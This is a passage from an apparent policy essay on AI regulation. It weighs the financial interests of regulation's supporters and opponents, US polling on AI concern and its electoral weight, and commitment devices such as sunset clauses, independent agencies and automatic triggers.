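The waiting period therefore most deserves Sacks's suspicion of all the parts of Amodei's plan. The proposal to put evaluators inside laboratories is harder to explain as self-interest, since it would expose Anthropic's own mistakes. A rule can also serve both a company and the public, as limits on CFCs did once DuPont saw a market for substitutes. It makes sense for someone other than the companies to set the thresholds and choose the evaluators.

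Opponents of regulation have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and his industry generally benefits from light regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political funds. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

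Groups that warn about AI also depend on money from people with strong views. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose philanthropy has funded a large share of AI safety work, was an early investor in Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047 while the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, held a stake in a start-up that might have sold safety services to developers. He gave up the stake after critics complained. A group set up to warn about a danger may also find it hard to conclude that the danger is small.

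These interests don't all align. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its signers included people who want AI to advance faster. A group's funding is a reason to check its claims, but it is not proof that they are false. It is more useful to ask whether the group would have said the same thing if the danger were small. An incumbent might ask for rules in either case, so its request is weak evidence of danger. Employees who ask for a slowdown that could reduce the value of their own shares provide somewhat stronger evidence.

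### Concern in polls and at elections

Most Americans say they are worried about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October 2026, found that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

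Agreeing with a pollster is easy, however, and politicians care more about what changes votes. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. Through 2025, about 1% or fewer named AI or technology, far behind the economy, immigration and the government itself. The events of 2026 may well have raised that figure, but it would have to rise a great deal to rival the figure for the cost of living.

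A popular position wins a candidate few votes if voters rank the issue low. Suppose 1% of voters choose a candidate on AI alone, and split as AP-NORC's respondents did, with 64% for the candidate who wants to slow AI down and 8% for the opponent. The first candidate gains a net 0.56 percentage points. That could decide a close race, but a few million dollars of hostile advertising might easily cancel it, even if the ads never mention AI.

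Voters may also rank an issue low because politicians rarely talk about it. Job losses from AI would probably make voters care about it sooner than any warning about catastrophe would, but they might also push lawmakers to protect jobs instead of preventing the harms that most worry safety researchers.

### Binding later governments

Support for early action tends to fade, so its advocates look for ways to make a policy last, which Boston calls commitment devices. Finland's constitution, for instance, requires each government to report on the future once every parliamentary term, and a permanent parliamentary committee reviews the report. Boston thinks this probably gives politicians a longer view, but he found the latest report bland, and everyday policymaking remained largely separate from the process.

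A sunset clause, which Romano and ICLE both recommend, binds a government in the opposite direction by making a law expire unless it is renewed. This limits the damage from a bad rule, but it also means that supporters must pass a new law to keep the rule, instead of opponents having to pass one to repeal it. Suppose any new law needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, and each has an independent 70% chance of agreeing. Renewal then succeeds only about 34% of the time. If the law were permanent and its repeal faced the same odds, it would survive about 66% of the time.

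A sunset clause suits rules whose lapse would do little harm, such as a reporting format. It is riskier for a rule that guards against irreversible harm, because a few months without the rule could matter. Legislators could reduce this risk by keeping the old rule in force until they have voted on its replacement, and by requiring an independent review a year before the scheduled expiry.

Independent agencies can act when elected politicians would rather not, as central banks do when they raise interest rates, but governments can abolish such bodies or dismiss their members. Boston lists several long-term advisory bodies that governments later abolished, including Britain's Central Policy Review Staff, which lasted from about 1970 to 1983. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several US commissions that Congress had designed to be independent. An AI agency would also need experts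 who can earn far more at AI companies, so it could come to depend on those companies for staff and information. Funding the agency through a fee on frontier developers would protect it from budget cuts, but the developers might then expect some influence.

Automatic triggers remove the need for a new vote when a threshold is crossed. Congress tried this in 1985 with the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which ordered spending cuts if the budget deficit exceeded yearly targets. When the targets became hard to meet, Congress loosened them in 1987, then replaced the system in 1990. A 1997 formula for limiting Medicare payments to doctors did even worse. Congress overrode its cuts 17 times from 2003 onwards, then repealed it in 2015. Yet Social Security payments have risen automatically with prices since 1975, and few politicians would risk stopping the increases.

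Triggers seem to last when they give people a benefit and to fail when they impose a large, sudden loss on a group that can organise. A rule that halts a frontier model just before its release would impose such a loss on a powerful company. The trigger would be more likely to last if it began with smaller steps and if cancelling it required a public vote. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adjustable cap has a similar advantage, because the regulator never has a reason to abandon it. But no device can bind a legislature determined to change its mind, so early rules also need an organised group that would lose if they disappeared. Testing firms, insurers and developers that have already paid to comply could all defend the rules, though partly for commercial reasons.
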